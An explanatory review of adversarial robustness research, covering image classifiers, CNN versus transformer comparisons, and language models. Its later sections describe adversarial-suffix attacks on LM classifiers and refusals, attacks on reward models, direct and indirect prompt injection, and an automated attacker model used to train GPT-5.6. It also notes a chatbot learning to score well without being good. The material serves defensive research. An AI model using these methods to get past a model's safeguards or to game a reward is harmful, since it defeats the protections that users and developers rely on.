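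Larger networks follow the same pattern. In one family of WideResNets, increasing the number of parameters from 36 million to 415 million raised robust accuracy from 60.9 to 64.8 percent under the familiar attack, but only from 33.6 to 33.9 percent under the unfamiliar attacks.

### Networks far from the line

Some training methods transfer much better than the lines predict. Hypersphere embedding normalizes a network's features and final weights to a fixed length. The network trained with it ranked 70th under the familiar attack but third when Li, Wang and colleagues averaged results across the two kinds of shift. Its accuracy under the unfamiliar attacks was 16 points above the prediction. Adaptive smoothing was 9 points above its own prediction and ranked first overall. Neither method trained on the unfamiliar attacks, so these results count against any claim that adversarial training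 must produce only narrow robustness.

These results still need to be confirmed with stronger attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues used a fast method for the norm-limited attacks and checked that its results were, on average, within a fraction of a point of AutoAttack's. They report no similar check for the warps, color changes and perceptual attacks. Those attacks may miss more of an unusual network's errors, which would make the network look more robust than it is.

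Robustness can also fall more than expected. One network's robust accuracy fell by 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of 9. Three other networks trained with the same method had no such drop, so the cause is probably a detail of that training run. An evaluator who knew only the training method and the standard test score would have missed the drop.

The benchmark also includes five networks trained on corruptions instead of attacks. They labeled shifted images more accurately than the adversarially trained networks, but kept 1 percent or less of their accuracy under attack. Protection carries over better from attacks to corruptions. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have found adversarial training can bring competitive accuracy on corrupted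 images if they choose the size of the attack carefully.

### Why two defenses can conflict

Training a network against one attack can also make it less able to withstand another. Tramèr and Boneh explained in 2019 how this can happen, and the following example simplifies their argument. Suppose an image consists of 101 values. In class A, one value is a strong cue of +1 and the other 100 are weak cues of +0.1 each. In class B, all the signs are reversed.

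An ℓ∞ attacker may change every value by up to 0.2. This is enough to flip all 100 weak cues from +0.1 to −0.1, but it only lowers the strong cue from 1 to 0.8, so a classifier that uses the strong cue alone is safe. An ℓ1 attacker may change the values by a limited total amount, here 2. This attacker can use the whole amount to flip the strong cue from +1 to −1, but a classifier that adds up the weak cues is safe.

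No classifier is robust to both attackers. The ℓ∞ attacker can turn an image of class A into one with a strong cue of +1 and weak cues of −0.1, and the ℓ1 attacker can turn an image of class B into the same image. Any label the classifier gives that image is therefore wrong for one of the two originals.

Real images have many more cues, and attackers usually have smaller budgets relative to them, so the conflict need not be this severe. But it still explains why a developer can't assume that adding another attack to the training will leave existing protection intact. When Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues adjusted one CIFAR-10 network between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 protection, they similarly found that robustness to one attack fell as robustness to the other rose.

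### Reliance on spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training can also make a network rely more on spurious features, the cues that merely accompany an object. The tortoise from the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose the texture of its shell changes pixel values by about 5 steps, while land and sea backgrounds differ by about 60. An attacker who may change each value by 8 steps can erase the texture or replace it with a turtle's, but can barely alter the background. Training against this attacker therefore discourages the network from using the texture but not the background.

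The network then resists small attacks better but is more likely to misclassify a photograph of a tortoise on a blue carpet. Adversarial training favors large cues because they are hard to change within its perturbation limit, whether or not they define the object. If the spurious cue were faint instead, such as a photographer's watermark, the same training would discourage the network from using it.

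### Attempts to widen the protection

Developers can try to choose a threat model that covers more kinds of change. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, replaces the limit on pixel values with a limit on a perceptual distance. This distance compares the features that a network computes from the original image x and the altered image x′:

d(x, x′) = ‖ φ(x) − φ(x′) ‖

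The inner search then looks for the most damaging x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. A slight warp can change many pixels by large amounts while barely changing these features, so it may fall within the perceptual limit while far exceeding the ℓ∞ limit. Small color changes and faint noise can also fall within the perceptual limit. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the resulting protection against several unfamiliar attacks as high. They add that training had already exposed these networks to some of the attacks in their benchmark, which explains part of the advantage. The method widens the range of perturbations used in training, so its success is compatible with the view that protection stays close to what was trained.

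Training on varied images may also help robustness generalize. Alhamoud and colleagues trained networks on images from several domains and found that adversarial robustness carried over to a domain absent from training. This contradicts the strongest version of the view, that a defense works only on the kind of image used in training. However, the attack was the same in training and testing, and OODRobustBench suggests that changing the attack usually reduces robustness more than changing the images does, at least on CIFAR-10.

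Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues tried to combine defenses after training. They started from one robust network and fine-tuned copies of it against other attacks, which kept the networks' weights similar enough to average. If θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the weights of networks with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 protection, the combined network has the weights

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

Changing w₁, w₂ and w₃ lets a developer trade one kind of protection for another without further training. On CIFAR-10, the best average withstood all three attacks on 42.0 percent of images, compared with 47.2 percent for a network trained on all three attacks together. Some averages were nevertheless more robust to a particular attack than the network specialized against it. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the best average was 90 percent the ℓ∞ network and 10 percent the ℓ2 network, so the two defenses evidently reinforce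 each other to some extent.

More recently, *Generalist++* averaged networks repeatedly during training instead of once at the end. Each network specializes in one task, and every few passes through the data they all restart from the shared average. With one network trained on ordinary images and another on ℓ∞ attacks, a WideResNet reached 52.9 percent accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 59.0 percent under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Replacing the network trained on ordinary images with one trained on ℓ2 attacks raised ℓ2 accuracy to 68.1 percent and left ℓ∞ accuracy nearly unchanged at 53.3 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 3 points. The conflict between robustness to these two attacks therefore comes partly from the training method. Even so, the extra 9 points under ℓ2 attacks came from training on ℓ2 attacks.

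In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness across the attacks had improved, but every network did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. The strongest settings probably explain much of this worst-case result, since a large enough change to the input will defeat any classifier. The average is more useful when conditions vary by chance, but if an attacker can choose among the methods, the worst case is more useful.

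## Does architecture make a network robust when training is matched?

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, often 3 by 3 pixels, so each value in an early layer depends only on a small neighborhood. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses self-attention, which lets every patch draw on every other patch from the first layer on. Since about 2021, many researchers have claimed that this design makes transformers more robust than convolutional networks. If they are right, a developer could make a classifier more robust by choosing a different architecture, without more data, a larger model or special training.

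Supporters of the claim suggest that transformers are more robust partly because attention connects distant parts of an image. A transformer might therefore recognize a tortoise by its outline, while a convolutional network relies more on the texture of the shell. If a rock hides half the animal, the transformer can still use the visible patches. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) cites evidence that transformers tolerate occlusion, but only after large-scale pretraining. With little data, convolutional networks do better because their design already assumes that neighboring pixels are related. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes much of the transformers' advantage to a bias toward shape. It reports that they scored 28.1 percent on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult unmodified photographs, while comparable convolutional networks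 from the BiT family scored 6.5 percent.

### Why early comparisons could not settle it

The networks compared in the early studies differed in much more than their design. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, point out that earlier researchers had compared ResNet-50 with a transformer more than three times its size. The networks were also trained for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data) and with different data augmentation. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, add that one study compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, with convolutional networks trained only on the much smaller ImageNet.

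ImageNet-A is also a poor test for this purpose. Its creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 found hard to classify, which puts that network at a disadvantage. Scores on it also depend heavily on how the evaluator prepares the images. When Pinto and colleagues changed the preprocessing, the accuracy of one small BiT network rose from 11 to 27 percent, a difference almost as large as the one in *In Transformer We Trust?*

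Some recent comparisons have similar problems. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP models that OpenAI trained on the same data. The transformers did better than the ResNets on corrupted images, but also on clean ones, so they may simply be better classifiers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) concludes that transformers tend to use more robust features, but names only three transformers and notes that the best convolutional networks can match them.

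### Attacks

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a slightly smaller transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and both reached almost the same ordinary accuracy, 76.9 and 76.8 percent. When an attacker could change each pixel value by a quarter of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, ResNet-50's robust accuracy was 17.8 percent and DeiT-S's was 22.1 percent. At the usual ImageNet limit of 4 steps, both scored zero.

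The researchers then trained both networks against attacks. Under AutoAttack, the transformer DeiT-S reached 35.5 percent robust accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 26.4 percent. The two networks also used different activation functions, the simple nonlinear operations between layers. ResNet-50 used ReLU, which has a kink at zero, while DeiT-S used the smooth function GELU. With GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 35.5 percent. An activation function is part of a network's design, so architecture did matter here, but attention was not responsible for the gap.

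The transformer's advantage against a different attack came from data augmentation rather than architecture. The attacker placed four textured patches on each image, covering up to 10 percent of it. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 47.7 percent of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7 percent. DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of one photograph into another, and ResNet-50 had not. Adding CutMix raised ResNet-50 to 49.1 percent. DeiT-S's training included such augmentation to prevent overfitting, so the robustness it gave was incidental.

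By contrast, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) found that transformers were generally more robust to attack than convolutional networks of similar size. Their benchmark, *RobustART*, tests architecture and training technique separately. To compare architectures, they trained 49 networks for 100 epochs with the same basic augmentation, changing only the optimizer where a design required it.

This advantage appears mainly when the permitted changes are tiny. Under the worst of several attacks, the transformer ViT-B/16 had a robustness score of 22 percent at the smallest limits, which let ℓ∞ attacks change each pixel value by half a step, and below 0.1 percent at the middle limits, which allowed two steps. The ranking could also reverse, as when DeiT networks did better than ResNeXts, a convolutional family, at half a step but worse at two steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict between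 some earlier studies to differences in the permitted change.

Networks of the same type can also differ as much as networks of different types. Two convolutional networks in RobustART, WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3, were almost the same size and had almost the same accuracy on unattacked images, but scored 36.6 and 23.7 percent under the same half-step attack.

### Natural shifts

The transformer kept its advantage on unfamiliar images when training was matched. The table gives results from Bai and colleagues. The ImageNet-C column is an error score relative to AlexNet, so lower is better, and a score of 50 means about half as many errors. Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted so that they lose their original texture.

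| Network and training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error score | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S, 100 epochs | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-101, 300 epochs | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-S, 300 epochs | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 15.1 |

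The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that the training recipe matters more for robustness than they concluded. In their view, self-attention-like architecture was the key and the recipe had only subtle effects. But the best recipe for ResNet-50 closed about a third of its gap with DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two tests. With longer training, the larger ResNet-101 came within 2 points of DeiT-S on ImageNet-A. DeiT-S still led on all three tests with half as many parameters as ResNet-101, and training ResNet-50 to reproduce the outputs of DeiT-S did not transfer the advantage.

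Two members of the same team later showed that the advantage does not require attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave convolutional networks several other features of transformers while keeping the training recipe and computation about the same. One change was to cut the image into 16-by-16 patches at the start. This gave one network effective robustness, raising its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.8 to 17.2 percent and on sketches from 29.4 to 32.4 percent, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 80.0 to 77.9 percent.

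Larger filters and fewer activation and normalization layers also helped. With all the changes, a purely convolutional network beat DeiT-S by 2.4 points on Stylized-ImageNet and 3.9 on sketches, and was slightly better on ImageNet-C. The researchers chose some of these changes by their scores on the same tests, so part of the margin may come from that selection. But even a tie would show that a network doesn't need attention to be this robust.

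Pinto and colleagues object to training different architectures with the same recipe. Bai and colleagues had shortened DeiT-S's training and removed some of its usual augmentation, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 3 points. Pinto and colleagues instead kept each network's original recipe and matched the data, so all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their comparison included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional family that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no attention.

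| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Artistic renditions (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 936 | 78.2 | 30.8 | 47.6 | 35.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 196 | 86.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 195 | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 | 84.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 46.0 |

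ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are almost the same size and score within about 1.3 points of each other on every test, while the two transformers differ by 12 points on ImageNet-A. Whether a network is a transformer is therefore a weak predictor of its robustness to these shifts.

In one direct test of the proposed mechanisms, the same researchers placed a handwritten digit beside a small photograph. During training, a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could learn from either half. When they then randomized the photograph, 12 of the 13 networks kept at least 99.6 percent accuracy. When they randomized the digit instead, accuracy fell to about 48 percent, roughly chance. The remaining network, ViT-L/16, behaved almost the same way. Attention gave the transformers access to the whole image, but they still learned the digit, which was the easier cue, and mostly ignored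 the photograph.

Attention doesn't generally make a network favor shape over texture. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, ViT-L/16 chose the shape 47 percent of the time, more than any other network tested, and this preference may help it. But Swin-L, also a transformer, chose the shape only 30 percent of the time, less than the convolutional ConvNeXt-L at 35 percent. ConvNeXts also relied less on backgrounds than either kind of transformer.

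### How a shared recipe can favor one design

In RobustART, convolutional networks did better than transformers on natural shifts, the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found. The convolutional networks also handled changes in the software that decodes and resizes images better. The most likely reason is that the shared training recipe suited transformers badly. With it, ViT-B/16 reached 66.7 percent ordinary accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 76.3 percent.

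Tang and colleagues also measured robustness to corruptions, and whether ViT-B/16 or ResNet-50 did better depended on how they were trained. The measure was 100 minus the ImageNet-C error score, so higher is better. With the shared recipe, ViT-B/16 scored 30 and ResNet-50 scored 41.4. A recipe designed for transformers raised ViT-B/16 to 41.5. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ViT-B/16 from 30 to 50, while ResNet-50 gained only about 1 point.

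Training every network with the same recipe removes one source of unfairness but can introduce another. A recipe with little data and weak augmentation favors convolutional networks, because a transformer has to learn more from its data. Comparing each architecture under the recipe that suits it best is more useful for choosing a network, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

### Does architecture change how well robustness can be trained?

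Architecture matters much more for robustness to attacks when developers use adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained several architecture families on ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks of up to 4/255, then measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 24 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 57 | 46.7 |
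| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 48 | 54.3 |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 47 | 55.6 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 83 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 84 | 56.8 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84 | 57.3 |

ConvNeXt-S beat ResNet-152 by almost 8 points with fewer parameters, and Swin-B beat ViT-B by a similar margin at the same size. Swin and ConvNeXt differed by only about a point, which could easily be chance in a test of 1,000 images. Training choices mattered about as much as these differences between families. Swin-S reached only 48.7 percent without augmentation or the other training refinements that Liu and colleagues tested.

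The side effects of adversarial training also depend on the architecture. It lowered ConvNeXt-B's average accuracy over ten ordinary and shifted test sets from 49.3 to 42.9 percent, but raised ViT-B's from 35.8 to 39.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacked images act as extra data augmentation for ViT, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images. But transformers can be harder to train this way. When Bai and colleagues first trained DeiT-S, it reached about 4 percent robust accuracy under a short PGD attack. Introducing data augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44 percent.

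It is less clear which design helps trained robustness carry over to other attacks. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained architectures under several norm-limited attacks and found that transformers often generalized better. It attributed this to their sparser weights, more of which were close to zero.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* found the opposite for networks pretrained and then fine-tuned for robustness. The study covered 40 pretrained networks, two training losses, three fine-tuning methods and six small datasets. Fine-tuning used ℓ∞ attacks, and the tests added ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. With full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k ranked first, with an average accuracy of about 66 percent over all datasets and conditions, including clean images.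 Two versions of CoAtNet, which combines convolution and attention, came next with about 63 percent. A convolutional network was best on all six datasets.

The result also depended on the training loss and the extent of fine-tuning. The TRADES loss helped convolutional and combined designs more than ordinary adversarial training did, but made little difference for transformers. With only five epochs of fine-tuning, or with training limited to the final layer, the three best configurations all started from networks that had already been adversarially trained. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best such configuration ranked ninth.

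This is good evidence that attention isn't necessary for robustness to carry over, but weaker evidence that convolution is better. ConvNeXt was the only large convolutional design in the study, so its success may not extend to other convolutional designs. The datasets had between about 1,000 and 7,000 training images, and no network had more than about 90 million parameters, so larger transformers with more data might do better. Each configuration also had the same 140 minutes for tuning its training settings, which favors networks that train quickly.

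### A source of robustness or a condition for it

Architecture can make a network more robust to natural shifts. Cutting images into patches improved a convolutional network's performance on sketches with the same data and training recipe, even though its ordinary accuracy fell. But the effect was only a few points, and pretraining data can matter much more. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ImageNet-21K pretraining raised average accuracy over the ten test sets from 35.4 to 57.4 percent for ViT-L and from 51.0 to 57.4 percent for ConvNeXt-L, so the convolutional network's 15.6-point advantage disappeared with more data.

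For attacks of the usual size, architecture is better described as an aid to adversarial training than as a source of robustness. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both had zero robust accuracy. With it, changing only the activation function raised robust accuracy by 9 points. The useful design features are found in both convolutional networks and transformers, so attention alone is little reason to choose a transformer for robustness.

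## Language models: size, targeted training and unfamiliar attacks

Making image classifiers larger helped much more against fixed obstacles than against an attacker who searches for failures. We can compare size with targeted training more closely in language models, because Howe and colleagues attacked the same models before and after adversarial training. Their largest model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as their smallest.

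The models come from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models were all trained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little besides size. The Qwen2.5 models are more capable and were trained on up to 18 trillion tokens of unreleased data. The researchers turned the models into classifiers and fine-tuned each on 20,000 examples of a task. Four of the six tasks were recognizing spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two conversations showed the more helpful chatbot or the more harmless one. The other two were simple procedures, checking whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer.

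Classifiers suit this comparison because a wrong label is a clear failure and small models can do most of the tasks. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, labeled 98 percent of emails correctly when not under attack. The researchers also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, but before any attack, the smallest model refused only 56 percent of them, compared with 98 percent for the largest.

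In the main experiments, every attack adds a short string to the end of the prompt. One attack picks the string at random, and two others search for a string that causes an error. The stronger search uses gradients, which requires access to the model's weights.

### Size without targeted training

On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, though, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

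Higher accuracy doesn't explain why size improved robustness on some tasks but not others. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, accuracy without an attack rose by about 9 points on film reviews and 8 points on word length, but only the film-review classifiers became more robust. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had warned that the link they found between accuracy and consistency might not extend to strong attacks, and this result supports that warning.

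Size appeared to help more in the chat models, where each larger model kept refusing under attack more often than the next smaller one. But their developers had given them safety training, so this robustness is trained rather than incidental. Howe and colleagues think the trend arose because larger models learn more from each safety example.

Robustness also depended on how much computation the attacker spent. For each model, the attack success rate ρ and the attacker's compute κ roughly followed a line:

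log₁₀(ρ/(1−ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds of success by 10ᵃ. If a were 0.5, for example, a success rate of 1 percent would rise to about 3 percent, and one of 50 percent to about 76 percent. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to defeat, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so larger models always required more compute to attack in absolute terms.

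### Five rounds of adversarial training

The researchers then trained the same classifiers against the gradient-based attack, in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the unaltered data, with at most 80 percent from the pool. The draw favors recent attacks and those that still cause large errors.
3. Train on these 1,000 examples, then start the next round with a slightly stronger attack.

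The attack has to become stronger because an attack of fixed strength soon stops finding failures, and the model would then have nothing new to learn from.

On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent at every model size. Without it, lowering the rate on film reviews from almost 100 percent to below 20 percent had required a 1,500-fold increase in parameters, even against a much weaker version of the attack. Accuracy on unattacked text stayed the same or rose, whereas image classifiers usually lose several points of ordinary accuracy from this kind of training. This may be because each language task has only two possible answers and four of the six are fairly easy.

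Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each round used more. Where large models started out more robust, they kept that advantage but did not increase it.

### Changing the attack

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on attacks that differed from the training attack in strength, method or position. The table summarizes the results for Pythia.

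| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, at the end of the prompt | The same, with twice as many search steps | Protection carried over | Protection carried over |
| Gradient-based, at the end | A weaker search, at the end | Carried over | Carried over |
| Random string, at the end | Gradient-based, at the end | Attack success fell from above 95% to below 75% | Less benefit |
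| Gradient-based, at the end | The same, 90% of the way through the prompt | Improved slowly or stopped improving | Mostly carried over |
| Gradient-based, at the end | The same, at the start | Did not reliably carry over | Did not reliably carry over |

Moving the string to the start of the prompt defeated the training at every model size, though a person would recognize the same kind of gibberish in either place. This may be because the classifiers had learned to discount whatever came last rather than to recognize text irrelevant to the task. The image networks trained on one kind of noise similarly failed on another.

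The results support the view that trained robustness extends mainly to attacks close to those used in training, but they also suggest that it extends further in larger models. When the attack string moved only slightly, large models kept most of their protection. Task difficulty also mattered. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, withstood the slightly moved string on spam but not on harmlessness. The researchers ran the test with the string at the start with only one random seed because it required a lot of compute, so that result needs repeating.

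Training on random strings helped small models more than large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can improve a lot by learning a simple rule about strange endings, while large models already do well enough that only training on a stronger attack helps them.

### Who gains from more compute

Both sides can buy robustness or break it with more compute, so Howe and colleagues measured how the two amounts grow together. They fixed the attack success rate at 2 percent and plotted the compute needed to attack one input against the compute spent on adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. The slope s of the resulting line gives

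attack compute needed ∝ (training compute)ˢ

The slope s was below 1 for every model size studied. If s were 0.6, for example, a developer who spent ten times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only about four times as much. The attacker therefore gains when both sides multiply their spending by the same factor.

For the same amount of training compute, attackers needed more compute to attack larger models. If this trend continued far beyond 12 billion parameters, attacking a model would eventually take more compute than defending it, though the researchers present this as a possibility rather than a forecast.

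The slope alone makes the developer's position look worse than it is, because the developer trains the model once while the attacker has to spend compute on every input. In one example on spam, adversarial training used 0.001 percent of a model's pretraining compute and cut an attack's success rate from 50 percent to under 10 percent. The attack used 0.0001 percent of pretraining compute on each email, so attacking ten emails took as much compute as the entire defense.

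But an attacker can switch to an attack that the developer didn't train against. The slope was less favorable to the developer when the attacker moved the string to a new position, and no amount of training in the study reliably protected against a string at the start. If the attacker can switch methods, the effort needed to find an unprotected one probably matters most, and these curves don't measure it.

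### Reward models: protection that partly carries over

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that assign scores to text. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. A reranker scores how well a passage answers a search query. Failure is easy to define for both. A reward model, for example, has made a mistake if someone edits a bad reply and it then outscores a good one, or if someone inserts an unrelated sentence into a good reply and its score rises.

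Larger reward models were not reliably more robust. The researchers tested three publicly available models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same 26 million preference judgments and, as far as the researchers know, none had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. Inserted sentences fooled larger models more often than smaller ones, although the larger models were better at judging replies.

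They then trained their own models, each against one kind of attack, and tested every model on all the kinds. The table gives attack success rates for three of these kinds. The figures for edits and inserted sentences use different standards of success, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Training | Spelling and word-order edits (%) | Gradient-guided word swaps (%) | Inserted sentences (%) |
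|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 2.33 |
| Reward model | Spelling and word-order edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 1.79 |
| Reward model | Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 2.04 |
| Reward model | Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 0.03 |
| Reward model | Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 0.03 |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 94.2 | 97.9 | 21.1 |
| Reranker | Spelling and word-order edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 23.0 |
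| Reranker | Inserted sentences | 96.2 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Reranker | Combined | 80.8 | 94.5 | 0.32 |

Training reward models on any one of these attacks gave some protection against the other two. For example, training on inserted sentences lowered the success rate of spelling and word-order edits by 8 points, compared with 26 points for training on the edits themselves. With the same training methods, rerankers trained on inserted sentences became slightly easier to fool with edits, and those trained on edits became slightly easier to fool with inserted sentences.

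Combining the methods usually worked best, without consistently reducing ordinary performance. But the reward model trained with the combined methods remained weak against a kind of attack left out of its training, in which another language model suggests plausible replacement words. That attack still succeeded 97 percent of the time, down from 99.3, though it needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49, so some protection had carried over.

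These success rates are high partly because the attacker could make up to 512 successive edits. In a separate test on a document retrieval model, Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training seemed to lower the success rate much more when the attacker had a smaller budget.

A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores tends to learn replies that score well without being good, a problem that the reward model's adversarial training did not cover. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with a combined reward model, another language model chose its replies over those of a chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model by 46 to 40 percent in one setting and 46 to 43 percent in another, with the rest ties. The gain is modest, but it suggests that protection against artificial edits carries over to some of the mistakes that matter in practice.

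### Marking what counts as an instruction

Language models that use tools face prompt injection, in which someone tries to make the model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. These instructions can come from the user (direct injection) or from material the model reads, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection). A model normally receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of tokens, which makes the two hard to separate.

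In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) trained models to rely on an explicit boundary between instructions and data. LLMON is a notation that wraps each piece of text in reserved tokens and labels it as an instruction, data or something else. Another block specifies the one instruction to carry out and the data to use. An ordinary user cannot produce the reserved tokens by typing similar characters.

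The researchers converted 4.4 million training examples to this notation and fine-tuned two IBM Granite models on them. Some examples contained up to three competing instructions that the model had to ignore, and 130,000 contained an injected instruction. The researchers then trained the models further on reasoning and other skills, and finally on about 1,000 pairs of better and worse responses to injections. The table shows robustness, the share of attacks that failed, for these models and for Granite models trained on conventional chat formatting, in a separate test with about 15,000 attack prompts.

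| Model | Format | Indirect attacks (%) | Direct attacks (%) | Multi-turn attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Conventional | 2.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | LLMON | 84.6 | 37.1 | 28.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | Conventional | 0.7 | 9.2 | 15.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | LLMON | 79.8 | 32.7 | 37.0 |

Against indirect attacks, the smaller model's robustness rose by 82 points. Protection carried over well to the attacks in this test that were unlike those in training. On these, robustness was 79 percent for the smaller LLMON model and 76 percent for the larger, compared with 90 and 84 percent on familiar attacks.

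The training carried over much less to attacks from the user, whether in one message or over a conversation of up to 20 turns, where robustness stayed between 28 and 37 percent. Shbita and colleagues had expected this. A hostile instruction from the user sits in the block that the model is supposed to obey, so the boundary gives the model no reason to reject it. The training seems to have taught a general rule, since it worked on unfamiliar attacks, but the rule applies only to attacks that cross the boundary.

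The larger model was no more robust than the smaller one against indirect or direct attacks. The training also lowered the larger model's score by 4.5 points in mathematics and by 1.4 points on average over six categories of ability, while the smaller model's average did not change. The main results come from using the notation and training on injections together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

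### Training GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker

Companies with far more compute can train another language model to find attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker at OpenAI, which was trained alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. This training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used the attacker's prompts in training GPT-5.6.

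In a smaller experiment, defenders became more robust on held-out tests when they trained against an attacker that kept learning than when they trained against a fixed one. This was true even when the fixed attacker could refine each attempt against the defender.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 on three kinds of material kept out of its training. They trained it on the weaker half of the attacker's prompts and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with many tools. Final robustness on these tests ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent.

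GPT-5.6 did better in other tests. The automated attacker succeeded less than 4 percent of the time in scenarios from a 2025 public competition. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for that competition, once the researchers corrected one grading error. On one hard class of direct injection, its robustness was 95.9 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1, an earlier model that had other robustness training but was not trained on attacks from this kind of automated attacker.

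Some of these tests are more demanding than others. People wrote the competition attacks against older models, and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. In the test with a success rate below 4 percent, the attacker could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had trained on prompts from that same attacker, so only the scenarios were new. The held-out coding tasks and datasets are better tests of unfamiliar conditions, and the scores on them were lower. Some of the remaining failures may come from grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from reaching 100 percent.

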